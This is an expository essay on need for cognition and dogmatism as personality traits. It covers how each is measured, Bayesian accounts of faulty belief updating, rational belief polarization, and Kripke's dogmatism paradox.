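# Need for cognition and dogmatism: enjoying thought versus failing to update beliefs

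## What need for cognition and dogmatism are

Need for cognition is the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. Dogmatism is unjustified certainty in one's beliefs that resists contrary evidence. Psychologists treat both as personality traits, or fairly stable differences between people, and measure them mainly with questionnaires. Surveys find only a modest negative relation between the two, although one might expect people who enjoy thinking to be more willing to reconsider their beliefs. The definitions also allow a person to be high in both.

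Ruth and Tom are invented examples. Ruth does a cryptic crossword every morning, reads long books about tax policy and argues about them at length. She has held the same political views since she was nineteen. She has met a good deal of evidence against some of them, and each time she has found an ingenious reason to dismiss it. Tom finds hard thinking tiring and would rather have instructions than a problem to solve. For years he believed that antibiotics cure colds, but he dropped the belief as soon as a pharmacist told him that viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't affect viruses.

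Ruth would agree with "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles that I must solve", one of the questionnaire items that Wabash College reproduces, and Tom would not. We learn from their answers what each of them likes doing, but much less about how they respond to facts that don't fit their beliefs. Need for cognition is a motive to think, while dogmatism concerns how a person handles evidence, and Tom handled his evidence well with hardly any thinking.

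Briñol and Petty make a similar distinction in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*. They group traits by motive, placing need for cognition under the wish for knowledge and dogmatism under the wish for consistency, meaning beliefs that don't contradict each other. They also separate how much a person thinks from the direction of that thinking, for instance towards supporting a message or refuting it. They expect people who want knowledge to think extensively and largely objectively, because someone who simply wants to understand has no stake in the answer. But they caution that the need to know "does not assure objectivity", and cases like Ruth's show why that caution is necessary. Their grouping is more a convenience than a discovery, and they admit that the motives overlap. A person may want consistent beliefs because a picture without contradictions makes the world easier to predict.

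Need for cognition and dogmatism are both distinct from thinking ability. According to the encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition*, people who score low can match the quality and quantity of high scorers' thinking when a situation strongly calls for it, and high scorers may make little effort when little is at stake. Davies (2005), in *Dogmatism and the distinctiveness of opposite vs. different cognitive systems*, quotes an older distinction between measures of ability, which show how well a person can think, and measures of cognitive style, which show how the person habitually thinks. Davies counts dogmatism as a cognitive style. Need for cognition scores rise somewhat with intelligence, but a clever person may dislike hard thinking and a person of average intelligence may love it.

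### From a need for structure to a taste for thinking

The phrase "need for cognition" originally had a different meaning. In 1955, Arthur Cohen, Ezra Stotland and Donald Wolfe used it for "a need to structure relevant situations in meaningful, integrated ways", and to make sense of experience. They thought of this need as something like hunger, in that a person who remains confused by a situation feels tension and deprivation, which drive them to impose some structure and understand more. The tension goes away once the situation makes sense to them.

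A person can satisfy the need Cohen described without doing the thinking themselves. If a car starts making a strange noise, a driver with a strong need of this kind wants an explanation, and a confident mechanic can provide one in a sentence. Later studies using Cohen's measures found a similar pattern. High scorers avoided ambiguity and wanted a meaning, even if they had to get it from a rule of thumb or an expert instead of examining the information themselves. These results make it hard to maintain Cohen and colleagues' claim that their idea differed from intolerance of ambiguity, the tendency to find unclear or many-sided situations threatening, which Else Frenkel-Brunswik had described a few years before their work.

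Cohen's need is closer to what psychologists now call need for closure, the desire for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. The questionnaire in Webster and Kruglanski (1994), *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, covers predictability, order and structure, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and close-mindedness. The first three nearly describe the 1955 concept.

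Cacioppo and Petty (1982), in *The need for cognition*, kept the existing term but redefined it as the tendency to "engage in and enjoy thinking". By "need" they meant only a likelihood or tendency, not a bodily lack that builds up until something relieves it. Under their definition, the reward is the thinking itself rather than the answer. A driver high in need for cognition would enjoy looking under the bonnet for a fault, and might even be disappointed if a mechanic explained it in one sentence.

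The change in definition matters a good deal for dogmatism. On Cohen's definition, a rigid creed meets the need very well because it makes sense of nearly everything, so we would expect people with a strong need to be drawn to dogma. On the 1982 definition, a creed has no such advantage. It may give people who enjoy thinking plenty to work on, as theology and Marxist economics have, or it may bore them by closing questions too early. People who enjoy thinking will do more of it, but the 1982 definition alone gives no firm prediction of whether the extra thinking will weaken or strengthen their beliefs.

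### Rokeach and the closed mind

Milton Rokeach introduced dogmatism to psychology in response to *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), in which Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford described a rigid, submissive and intolerant type of person and tied it to the political right. Rokeach thought they had failed to separate what a person believes from how the person believes it, since a communist or a member of some school of psychology could be as rigid as a fascist. His papers of 1954 and 1956 and his book *The Open and Closed Mind* (1960) set out a theory of rigid belief meant to apply whatever the belief was about.

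Rokeach's theory concerns how a whole mind is organised. It holds that everyone has a system of beliefs, which they accept, and a system of disbeliefs, which they reject. These systems range from open to closed. In an open system the parts are connected, so a person can see what a rejected doctrine has in common with an accepted one, and new information about one part affects others. In a closed system the parts are isolated from one another. Beliefs about absolute authority, about who is to be trusted without question, are at its centre, and they determine which other people the believer will tolerate and on what terms. Davies, summarising later research, reports that highly dogmatic people try hard to avoid inconsistency and react to information that does not fit by ignoring it, playing it down or selectively forgetting it.

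Rokeach also proposed a reason why some minds are closed. In his account, belief systems serve both "the need for a cognitive framework to know and to understand" and a need to ward off threatening aspects of reality. The stronger the second need is relative to the first, the more closed the system becomes. The first need closely resembles Cohen's need for cognition, published within a year of Rokeach's first paper. In the 1950s, then, a need to make sense of things was part of the explanation of belief in general, including the beliefs of closed minds.

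Davies tested the claim about isolated compartments with a word memory task. Students saw three words for two seconds, read out numbers for twenty seconds as a distraction, and then recalled the words. Recall gets worse when the words on successive trials come from one category, and in the first experiment it fell from 88 percent to 53 percent over three trials. If the fourth set comes from a new category, recall recovers, and the size of the recovery indicates how separately the person's memory stores the two categories. Davies compared 64 students from the top third of dogmatism scores with 64 from the bottom third. When the switch was between fruits and flowers, the groups recovered similar shares of the lost recall, 62 and 59 percent, contrary to Davies's prediction. A second experiment, with new groups of the same size, switched between favourable words such as "success" and unfavourable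 ones such as "danger". The highly dogmatic students recovered 82 percent of the lost recall and the others 31 percent.

Davies concluded that dogmatic people keep opposites apart but do not divide up everything else more sharply than other people do. This fits Rokeach's emphasis on the separation between belief and disbelief, though Davies reached this interpretation only after the first experiment had failed. Davies also used word lists, which are very different from convictions. Davies acknowledges that the statements in the short version of Rokeach's questionnaire used in the study are not balanced, so a student could be placed in the dogmatic group partly because of a tendency to agree with any statement.

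### Certainty without good grounds

Most researchers now start from a shorter definition, "relatively unchangeable, unjustified certainty", which Altemeyer first published in 1996 and uses again in *Dogmatic Behavior Among Students* (2002). Altemeyer objected that even after decades there was very little evidence that Rokeach's questionnaire, the most widely used, measured dogmatism.

Altemeyer's definition drops Rokeach's compartments, absolute authority and threat. Those may cause dogmatism, but a person who is immovably certain without good grounds is dogmatic whatever the cause. One of Altemeyer's items asks respondents whether their beliefs fit together perfectly into a crystal-clear picture, and agreement raises their dogmatism score. Rokeach, by contrast, would have expected a closed mind to be divided into compartments. Perhaps both are right, since a person may feel that their beliefs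 fit perfectly because they never compare the ones that conflict.

Under this definition, certainty alone does not make someone dogmatic, or anyone who is sure that seven is a prime number would be. A strong belief can also still be open to change. Altemeyer asked students to imagine that scientifically validated scrolls had been found, proving that the story of Jesus was largely borrowed from earlier Greek myths. Among students who had believed equally strongly that Jesus was the son of God, those with high dogmatism scores said the scrolls would have no effect on their belief, while those with low scores said the scrolls would seriously change it. What people say they would do is weak evidence of what they would do, but the example shows the difference between how firmly a person believes something and whether anything could change that belief.

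A dogmatism questionnaire measures how certain people say they are and whether they say any discovery would change their minds. It can't establish through self-report that their certainty is unjustified, because people who thought so would hardly be certain. Researchers have to establish the lack of good grounds in some other way, usually by choosing a topic on which the evidence is fairly clear.

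Altemeyer, like Rokeach, wanted a measure of dogmatism that applied to any set of beliefs, and wrote the items with that aim. In samples made up mainly of students in Manitoba, and sometimes their parents, people who scored higher on dogmatism also tended to score higher on right-wing authoritarianism. People whose basic outlook was religious scored higher on dogmatism than those who built their lives around socialism, capitalism or a personal philosophy. Altemeyer concluded that dogmatism is more common on the right than on the left, but expected to find some among the advocates of any cause. This doesn't refute Rokeach, because a trait can be defined neutrally and still be more common in some groups than in others.

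### Scales, correlations and names

Nearly all the evidence on the two traits comes from self-report scales, on which respondents rate a list of statements. UBC Sauder's *Need for Cognition (NFC)*, for example, gives a rating format from 1, "extremely uncharacteristic of me", to 5, "extremely characteristic of me". Some statements, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", describe the opposite of the trait. The researcher reverses the ratings for these, so that a 1 counts as a 5 and a 2 as a 4, and then adds up all the ratings. Including reversed statements guards against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever its content. On a scale with equal numbers of both kinds, a person who agrees with everything scores in the middle instead of at the top.

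A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures vary together. Its square is the share of variance they have in common, roughly how much of the difference between people on one measure goes along with differences on the other. Altemeyer gives correlations of .50 to .65 between dogmatism and right-wing authoritarianism, which means they share between 25 and 42 percent of their variance. A correlation of −.25 means about 6 percent is shared.

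To see what six percent means in people, suppose that need for cognition and dogmatism correlate at −.25 and that both follow a bell curve. About 42 percent of people in the upper half on need for cognition would then also be in the upper half on dogmatism, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. About a fifth of the population would share Ruth's combination in at least a mild form, and another fifth would share Tom's.

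Reliability is the degree to which a scale gives consistent scores rather than noise. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, depends on how strongly the items correlate with one another and on how many there are. For k items with an average correlation of r̄, and similar variances, it comes to

alpha = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄).

Altemeyer's scale has 20 items with an average correlation of about .30, which gives a reliability of 6 / 6.7, or about .90. The items of Rokeach's scale correlate at only about .10. Twenty such items would give a reliability of .69, and forty would give .82, so a long questionnaire can be fairly reliable even when its items are only weakly related. Unreliable scales also make the correlation between two traits look weaker than it is. If two scales each have a reliability of .80, an observed correlation of −.25 corresponds to about −.31 between the traits. A perfectly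 reliable scale may still measure the wrong thing, because reliability is only about consistency.

Factor analysis is a way to find out how many things a scale measures. It looks for the smallest number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce the correlations among the items. If everyone who likes complex problems also likes abstract ideas and long deliberation, one factor is enough. The method can mislead when people answer carelessly. *Short-Scale Construction Using Meta-Analytic Ant Colony Optimization* (Schroeders et al., 2024) pooled 87 samples, totaling 90,215 people, who had answered the 18-item need for cognition scale. Half of the items are reversed, so that agreeing with them indicates a dislike of thinking. A respondent who agrees with everything therefore seems both to like and to dislike thinking, and enough such respondents will produce what looks like a second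 trait. The paper compared six statistical models, and the one that best handled the effect of the wording combined a single trait with a general tendency to agree.

Researchers choose the names of factors themselves, though, and names can mislead in two ways. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two scales measure the same thing because their names agree. For example, Cohen's need for cognition is a wish for answers, while the 1982 version is a liking for questions, so combining findings from both would mix two different traits. The jangle fallacy is assuming that two scales measure different things because their names differ. Need for cognition and "typical intellectual engagement", a trait from research on intelligence, correlate at .78 and so share 61 percent of their variance, which is enough for some researchers to argue that they are one trait. The remedy for both fallacies is to read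 the items and check whether the two scales correlate with each other and with other measures as they should. Abbreviations can also mislead, since "NFC" stands for need for cognition in some papers and need for closure in others.

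## How belief updating goes wrong, in terms of probability

To call someone's certainty unjustified, we need some idea of how far the evidence should have moved them. Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, provides one. It is easiest to use with odds. Someone who thinks a claim is 80 percent likely to be true gives it odds of 4 to 1, since they think it four times as likely to be true as false. If they hold this view before seeing a new piece of evidence, these are their prior odds. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then

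posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose Ruth thinks it 80 percent likely that a tax cut raised employment in her region, which is odds of 4 to 1. New payroll figures show no rise, and she accepts that such figures would be eight times as probable if the cut had failed as they would be if it had worked. Multiplying her odds by the likelihood ratio of 1/8 gives new odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33 percent. She should now think the cut probably failed, though without much confidence.

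Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, each unit is one doubling of the odds, so Ruth's prior is worth +2, the payroll figures are worth −3, and the total of −1 means odds of 1 to 2. We can then describe mistakes by attaching a weight to each part:

log posterior odds = a · log prior odds + b · log likelihood ratio.

Updating is correct when a = b = 1. If Ruth gives the evidence a weight of b = 0.25, the figures count for −0.75 instead of −3. She ends at 1.25, which is odds of about 2.4 to 1, or 70 percent. If she weighs the evidence properly but counts her prior twice, so that a = 2, she ends at 4 − 3 = 1, which is 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Either way she becomes less confident, and may feel she has taken the figures seriously, but she still thinks the cut worked when she should think it failed.

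Both mistakes are forms of prior over-weighting, which means letting the prior count for more, or the evidence for less, than the rules of probability allow. They are hard to tell apart in Ruth's case but lead to different results when the evidence is neutral or favourable. In the table, everyone starts at 80 percent except the person who is already certain.

| How the person updates | Evidence 8:1 against | Neutral evidence | Evidence 8:1 in favour |
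|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly (a = b = 1) | 33% | 80% | 97% |
| Under-weights evidence (b = 0.25) | 70% | 80% | 87% |
| Counts the prior twice (a = 2) | 67% | 94% | 99% |
| Ignores the prior (a = 0) | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| Starts out certain | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People who under-weight evidence update too little in both directions, so even supporting evidence leaves them less confident than it should. People who count the prior twice become more confident even when the evidence has no bearing on the question. Ruth could easily do this by accident. She may have reached her 80 percent partly because an economist she trusts favoured the tax cut, and then, on seeing the payroll figures, remember the economist's opinion and weigh it against them as if it were a new reason. Small excesses also build up. With a = 1.1, ten pieces of neutral evidence would raise her odds from 4:1 to about 36:1.

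### Urns, chips and engineers

In the 1960s psychologists began comparing people's answers with Bayes's rule, mostly in tasks that involved drawing coloured chips from bags or urns. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, first published in 1968, Edwards (2013) reported that people change their opinions in an orderly way but too little. As a rough guide, it took "anywhere from two to five observations to do one observation's worth of work". Edwards called this conservatism, in a non-political sense.

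In a standard problem there are two urns, one with 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue, the other with the proportions reversed. The experimenter picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, of which eight are red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the urn is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the sample is equivalent to four red chips. The odds are therefore about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. Most people say 70 or 80 percent. Since 70 percent is the correct answer after a single red chip, someone who gives it has treated four red chips as one, and b is 0.25.

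However, the weight is not a fixed property of a person. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky posed similar problems about two decks of cards marked with two letters. Each letter appeared on two-thirds of the cards in one deck and one-third in the other. When four out of six cards drawn favoured a deck, the median answer was 68 percent and the correct answer was 80. With eight out of twelve, the median was 70 percent and the correct answer was 94. With forty out of sixty, the median was still 70 percent, but the correct answer was above 99.999. Those answers imply weights of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.06. People were apparently responding to the proportion of cards and hardly at all to their number. But Dale Griffin and Tversky found in 1992 that people overreact slightly to evidence when the two hypotheses predict nearly the same thing, for example that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the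 time or half the time.

In base-rate neglect, the opposite of prior over-weighting, a is too small. Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated this in 1973 with a description of a man called Jack, who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles and took no interest in politics. They told one group of participants that Jack came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that the set held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. However informative the description was, the second group's odds that Jack was an engineer should have been 5.4 times the first group's. Averaged over Jack and four similar descriptions, the two groups' answers were 50 and 55 percent, so the second group's odds were only 1.2 times the first's. That corresponds to a weight on the prior of about 0.12. Participants who received no description gave the proportion of engineers as their answer, which shows that people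 understood the base rate but neglected it when they had something more vivid to consider.

People can neglect both the prior and the evidence, because a and b are separate numbers and both can be below 1. In the sixteen papers on two-urn problems that give enough detail to calculate it, the best-fitting weight on the evidence is about 0.2, or about 0.4 where the experimenters paid for accuracy. The weight on the prior is about 0.6. People vary widely around these averages. In several later experiments, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer at all when they saw a new piece of evidence.

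These results are weaker evidence about dogmatism than they might seem, because participants have no stake in which urn the experimenter chose and take their prior from the instructions rather than from years of conviction. If anything, they give their priors too little weight. Base-rate neglect also shows that people can change their minds readily and still update badly. For example, a person with a = 0 would form a new view from each newspaper article they read.

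### Is conservatism a mistake?

Psychologists still disagree about why people under-react to chips drawn from an urn. Edwards thought the main cause was misaggregation: people know how much evidence each chip provides but are bad at combining several. They may instead misjudge how much evidence a whole sample provides. In 1968 Cameron Peterson, Wesley DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students to judge which urn a sample came from and to estimate how often each urn would produce each possible sample. The students' estimates were too even, so they overestimated the chance of unlikely samples. But their judgments about the urns were close to what Bayes's rule gives when applied to those estimates. This explains the poor results with large samples, but not why people also under-react to a single chip when they already know the probability of drawing it.

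DuCharme suggested in 1970 that people avoid answers close to 0 or 100 percent. This probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation. Griffin and Tversky used samples in which 3 results out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 or 10 out of 17 favoured one of two hypotheses. In each sample, three more results favour that hypothesis than count against it, so the correct answer is the same for all four. A general dislike of extreme answers would affect all four equally, but participants' answers became more cautious as the samples grew.

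Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, question whether conservatism is a mistake at all. Evidence from an unreliable source should move us less, and participants may not fully trust the experimenter. Participants in the classic studies would have had good reason for distrust, since the draws were often not random and the experimenter could feel for a chip of the desired colour. Corner and colleagues simulated a participant who follows Bayes's rule perfectly but assumes that the experimenter reports the colour of a randomly drawn chip correctly only 60 percent of the time. For this participant, a red chip in the 70/30 problem multiplies the odds by about 1.17 instead of 2.33. Like real participants, the simulated participant was conservative, and slightly more so with a 70/30 urn than with a 60/40 one.

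This is a good reason not to treat conservative answers as proof of irrationality, but Corner and colleagues supported it only with a simulation. They suggested that future experiments let participants draw the chips themselves to see whether the conservatism goes away. Their model also discounts every chip by the same proportion, so it does not explain Kahneman and Tversky's card problems, where the weight people gave the evidence fell sharply as the sample grew.

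Distrust raises the same problem outside the laboratory. If Ruth gives the payroll figures a quarter of their proper weight, she may be updating badly, or correctly given her belief that the statistics office is unreliable. To tell which, we would need to know why she distrusts the office and whether she distrusts it equally when its figures suit her.

### Beliefs that evidence cannot reach

Some failures come from the starting probability rather than the weights a and b. A probability of 100 percent means infinite odds, and evidence that divides those odds by eight leaves them infinite. A person who starts out certain can therefore apply Bayes's rule correctly for a lifetime and never change their mind. The same is true of a person who starts at zero.

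Evidence can overturn extreme confidence, but not certainty. Someone who puts the odds at a million to one in favor of a claim needs only seven independent pieces of evidence as strong as Ruth's payroll figures to think it more likely false than true, because each piece divides the odds by 8, and seven of them divide the odds by about two million. Altemeyer's question about the scrolls reveals this difference. The students who said such a discovery would change nothing were answering as if their odds were infinite, while others who held the same belief just as strongly were not.

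A belief can also become immovable because it affects how a person perceives the evidence. Someone with a severe fear of dogs may spend an hour in a room with a friendly Rottweiler and come out more frightened than before. The dog wags its tail and wants to play, but because of their prior, the person experiences each approach as the start of an attack, then counts their alarm as further proof that dogs are dangerous. Such a prior is sometimes called a trapped prior.

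Suppose a person's expectations distort how they read evidence, so that its apparent value is its true value plus the value of the prior, with all values measured in doublings of the odds. Ruth starts at +2, or 4 to 1. The payroll figures are worth −3 but look to her like −1, so she ends at +1, or 2 to 1, the same result as counting the prior twice. A second set of equally bad figures would take her to 1 to 2, so she does change her mind, though late. To someone who starts at +4, or 16 to 1, the same figures look like +1, and their odds rise to 32 to 1. A second set raises them to 128 to 1. Repeated contrary evidence of this strength eventually changes the mind of anyone who starts below 8 to 1, but each new piece makes anyone who starts above that more confident.

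This may be why therapists who treat phobias usually begin with something mild, such as photographs of dogs. The patient's fear of a photograph is weak enough that they can notice when nothing bad happens. Political and religious convictions could plausibly work the same way, but this is a guess. A trapped prior is a departure from Bayes's rule. A reasoner who kept the value of the evidence separate from the prior would always move in the right direction, however slowly.

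The last failure is not looking for evidence. Bayes's rule applies to the evidence we have, so someone who never reads the other side's books may still update correctly on everything they do read. Even so, they should allow for how the evidence reached them. Suppose Ruth's newspaper prints every study that favours tax cuts and no others. If it could have found a favourable study whether or not tax cuts work, then seeing one in print is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. If she knows how the paper selects studies and still treats each one as a fair sample of the research, she is giving it too much weight. If she doesn't know, her reasoning may be sound even though her evidence is poor.

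### Where need for cognition fits

Need for cognition corresponds to neither a nor b. People who enjoy thinking work through more considerations, and the natural place for this in the model is the number of items:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + w₁·log LR₁ + w₂·log LR₂ + … + wₙ·log LRₙ.

Each LR is the likelihood ratio of one consideration, and each w is the weight the person gives it. By the 1982 definition, a person high in need for cognition tends to have a larger n, meaning they think of more considerations, but the definition doesn't specify how much weight they give each one.

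The effect of a larger n on a belief depends on those weights. Suppose two people both start at 4 to 1 and consider equal numbers of arguments for and against, each worth 2 to 1. The first person gives each argument its proper weight, so the arguments cancel out and they stay at 4 to 1 however long they think. The second person counts the favourable arguments in full and finds a reason to dismiss each unfavourable one. This person is at 8 to 1 after two arguments, one on each side, and at 128 to 1, or over 99 percent, after ten. Someone with the same bias who lost interest after two arguments would stay at 8 to 1, much closer to the correct 4 to 1.

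The bias can be subtler. If the second person gives the unfavourable arguments half their proper weight, ten arguments still raise their odds from 4:1 to about 23:1. They could truthfully say that they had considered both sides and found some merit in the opposing arguments.

Extra thought is more useful to someone who under-weights all evidence equally. With b = 0.25, one set of payroll figures left Ruth at 70 percent, but three independent sets, each as bad as the first, would bring her down to 46 percent. She would still be far too confident, because the correct figure by then is below 1 percent, but she would be moving in the right direction. A larger n can make up for weights that are too low all round, but it adds to the error when the weights favour one side.

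Thinking can also mislead people when they count the same consideration more than once. The formula lets us add up considerations only if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one of them tells us nothing more about the rest. Ruth can easily think of five arguments for tax cuts that all depend on the same assumption about how businesses spend their money. If she adds them up as five, she counts one consideration five times. People who enjoy producing arguments will have more opportunities to make this mistake.

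Early findings give little sign that people who enjoy thinking weigh evidence more fairly, though later work could still show that they do. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reviews studies in which need for cognition did not predict myside bias, the tendency to search for, judge and produce evidence in ways that favour an opinion one is attached to.

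### Judging evidence by what one already believes

It is sometimes reasonable to judge a study partly by its result. If a report claims that a herb cures cancer, a sensible reader doubts the report. In 1993 Jonathan Koehler published experiments in which scientists rated research reports more highly when the results agreed with what they already believed. Bayes's rule can require such ratings, even though they look like bias. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) cite Koehler's paper in support of what they call a general consensus that such evaluations can be rational.

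This is because a surprising result bears on both whether the claim is true and whether the study is sound. Suppose Ruth is again 80 percent confident that the tax cut worked, and that before seeing a new study's result, she thinks there is an even chance the study is sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90 percent of the time, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. If the study finds that the cut failed, Bayes's rule lowers her confidence that the cut worked from 80 to 63 percent, and her confidence that the study was sound from 50 to 34 percent. If the same study had found that the cut worked, her confidence in its soundness should have risen to 60 percent. So she should rate two studies with identical methods quite differently if their results differ, and an opponent of the cut should rate them the other way round.

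The reasoning becomes circular if Ruth then uses the study's lower rating again. Her fall to 63 percent already allows for the possibility that the study was unsound. Suppose she now treats the 34 percent chance that it is sound as something she has learned about its methods, and recalculates from 80 percent. She will arrive at about 70 percent, because she has used her prior twice, first to discredit the study and then to resist it. If she throws the study out altogether, she stays at 80 percent. If she takes its supposed weakness as a sign that her opponents have no good evidence, the study may even raise her confidence above 80 percent.

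If Ruth instead checks the methods directly and finds that the researchers lost half their data, she has learned something new and should take it into account. But she is more likely to look for such flaws in a study she dislikes. If she goes line by line through studies that oppose her view and accepts supporting ones with little scrutiny, she will find more flaws in the opposing studies even when the two groups are equally good.

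Stanovich and Toplak call using prior beliefs to interpret new evidence knowledge projection, and accept that it is rational in many circumstances. The usual argument is that if most of our beliefs are true, judging new information by its fit with them will generally help us separate good information from bad. The benefit therefore depends on where the prior came from. A chemist who doubts a report of cold fusion is drawing on many earlier experiments. Stanovich and Toplak contrast testable beliefs, such as that roses are red, with distal beliefs, such as that drug companies make excessive profits, which observation cannot directly verify and which often come from a person's general worldview. Ruth's arithmetic is the same as the chemist's, but her prior is worse if she absorbed her confidence in tax cuts from her parents and has never tested it. Projecting it onto new studies will then mostly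 reproduce her parents' opinion.

### When careful reasoners move apart

Jern and colleagues show that two people who see the same evidence and both update correctly need not move in the same direction. In their main example, a patient has one of four invented diseases. L1 and L2 belong to one class, Y1 and Y2 belong to another, and the treatment depends only on the class. A test indicates the right disease 70 percent of the time and each of the wrong ones 10 percent of the time. Two doctors agree on all this and differ only in how common they think each disease is.

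| Disease | Class | Doctor A's prior | Doctor B's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L | 5% | 40% |
| L2 | L | 30% | 25% |
| Y2 | Y | 25% | 30% |
| Y1 | Y | 40% | 5% |

Doctor A thinks class Y is 65 percent likely, and Doctor B thinks the same of class L. They run the test twice, and it returns L1 once and Y1 once. After applying Bayes's rule, each doctor is 82 percent confident in their original diagnosis, even though the results seem to cancel out. This happens because the two results together make L2 and Y2 unlikely. Most of Doctor A's doubt about class Y came from the possibility of L2, so Doctor A becomes more confident in class Y. Doctor B becomes more confident in class L for the same reason, since most of Doctor B's doubt came from the possibility of Y2.

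Two people can move in opposite directions on the same evidence only when something besides the disputed claim affects what the evidence means. If the probability of the evidence depends on the claim alone, and both people agree on those probabilities, they share a likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction. With a third factor, divergence is not especially rare. Jern and colleagues filled in the probabilities at random for three simple arrangements with a third factor, 20,000 times for each version, and the two reasoners diverged in 5 to 12 percent of cases.

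They also gave the disease problem to 417 people online. The test results should have made some participants more certain of the class, made others less certain, and had no effect on a control group. Among participants who first had to say which of the two tests was more likely to be accurate, 43 percent became more certain when they should have, compared with 22 percent of the control group. When they should have become less certain, 63 percent did, compared with 39 percent of the control group. So people responded to the structure of the problem, but far from reliably. Among participants who weren't asked about the two tests, the most common response to results that should have made them more certain was to become less certain.

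Jern and colleagues use the same reasoning to reinterpret a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. Both shifts would be correct if, for example, people on each side thought that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. A supporter could then attribute the unfavourable study to the researchers' bias. With the illustrative probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, such a supporter's confidence should rise from 80 to 88 percent. But nobody asked the participants in 1979 what they thought about experts, and Jern and colleagues say only that a rational explanation remains possible. *Rational Irrationality* fits models of this kind to experimental data on beliefs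 about climate change to find out which factors contribute to the polarization.

Such explanations cannot justify every way of updating. Before Ruth sees the study of the tax cut, she can work out that it has a 38 percent chance of going against her and lowering her confidence to 63 percent, and a 62 percent chance of supporting her and raising it to 90. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is exactly 80 percent, where she started. This always holds for someone who follows Bayes's rule, so if one result would make them more confident, some other possible result must make them less so. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green, which no prior or background belief could make rational.

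The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks much real disagreement breaks this requirement. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he points out that people sort themselves into like-minded groups, and that their beliefs then often change in predictable ways. A student who moves to a very left-wing city can expect to become more left-wing. On the standard theory, a student who expects the evidence there to have that effect should become more left-wing before moving. Doctors A and B don't break the requirement, because neither could have known in advance that the tests would disagree in that way. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst accepts that the standard theory makes predictable polarization irrational whatever background beliefs people have, but he rejects the theory's assumption that a rational person's current opinion must always match their estimate of their future rational opinion.

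## When holding on to a belief is a failing

Bayes's rule specifies how far evidence should move a person's belief once they have taken it in, but not whether someone who already knows the answer needs to take in more. In a 1972 lecture, published in 2011, the philosopher Saul Kripke gave a paradoxical argument that seems to prove that anyone who knows something should resolve never to let evidence change their mind about it.

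### Kripke's paradox

*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes the steps of the argument, which run roughly as follows.

1. If a person knows one thing, knows that it implies another, and infers the second from the first, then they know the second. Philosophers call this principle closure.
2. If a claim is true, any evidence against it is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
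3. Suppose a person knows some claim, and also knows step 2.
4. Then they know that any evidence against the claim is misleading.
5. If a person knows that an action would have a consequence they want to avoid, and nothing else is at stake, they should resolve now not to take it.
6. Accepting evidence against the claim would cost them a true belief or give them a false one, so they should resolve now not to let such evidence influence them.

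Each step of the argument looks harmless, but the conclusion is that we should keep a closed mind. Kripke thought this was not, in general, a rational attitude to what we know, although he allowed that "sometimes the dogmatic strategy is a rational one".

Gilbert Harman, who was the first to publish the paradox, in 1973, replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Roy Sorensen gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemic Paradoxes*. A driver knows where their car is parked, and so seems to know that if Doug, a reliable colleague, reports seeing it towed, the report will be misleading. Then Doug reports exactly that. According to Harman, the driver can't dismiss the report, because after hearing it they no longer know that the car is there, and so no longer know that Doug is wrong.

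Sorensen's own reply concerns the sentence "If Doug reports a towing, his report is misleading". Usually, someone who knows an "if" sentence and then learns that its first half is true can infer the second half. Here, once the driver learns that Doug has reported a towing, the driver no longer has a reason to believe the sentence. Sorensen calls such sentences junk conditionals, because a person can know them but can't use them to learn anything else.

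An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that on 10,000 similar mornings, the car is where the driver parked it on 9,900 and has been towed on 100. Doug reports half of the real towings and mistakenly reports a towing on 1 percent of the other mornings, which makes 50 true reports and 99 false ones. The conditional fails only on the 50 mornings with a true report, so before hearing from Doug the driver can be 99.5 percent sure of it. Once Doug reports a towing, the morning must be one of the 149 with a report, and the chance that he is wrong is only 66 percent.

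Harman's reply did not satisfy Kripke, whose argument was about "a resolution to be made in advance". A dogmatist who acts early enough never encounters the evidence, and so never loses the knowledge. A friend of the nineteenth-century philosopher C. S. Peirce begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend argued that since Peirce agreed that free trade was the true doctrine, the newspaper could only mislead him.

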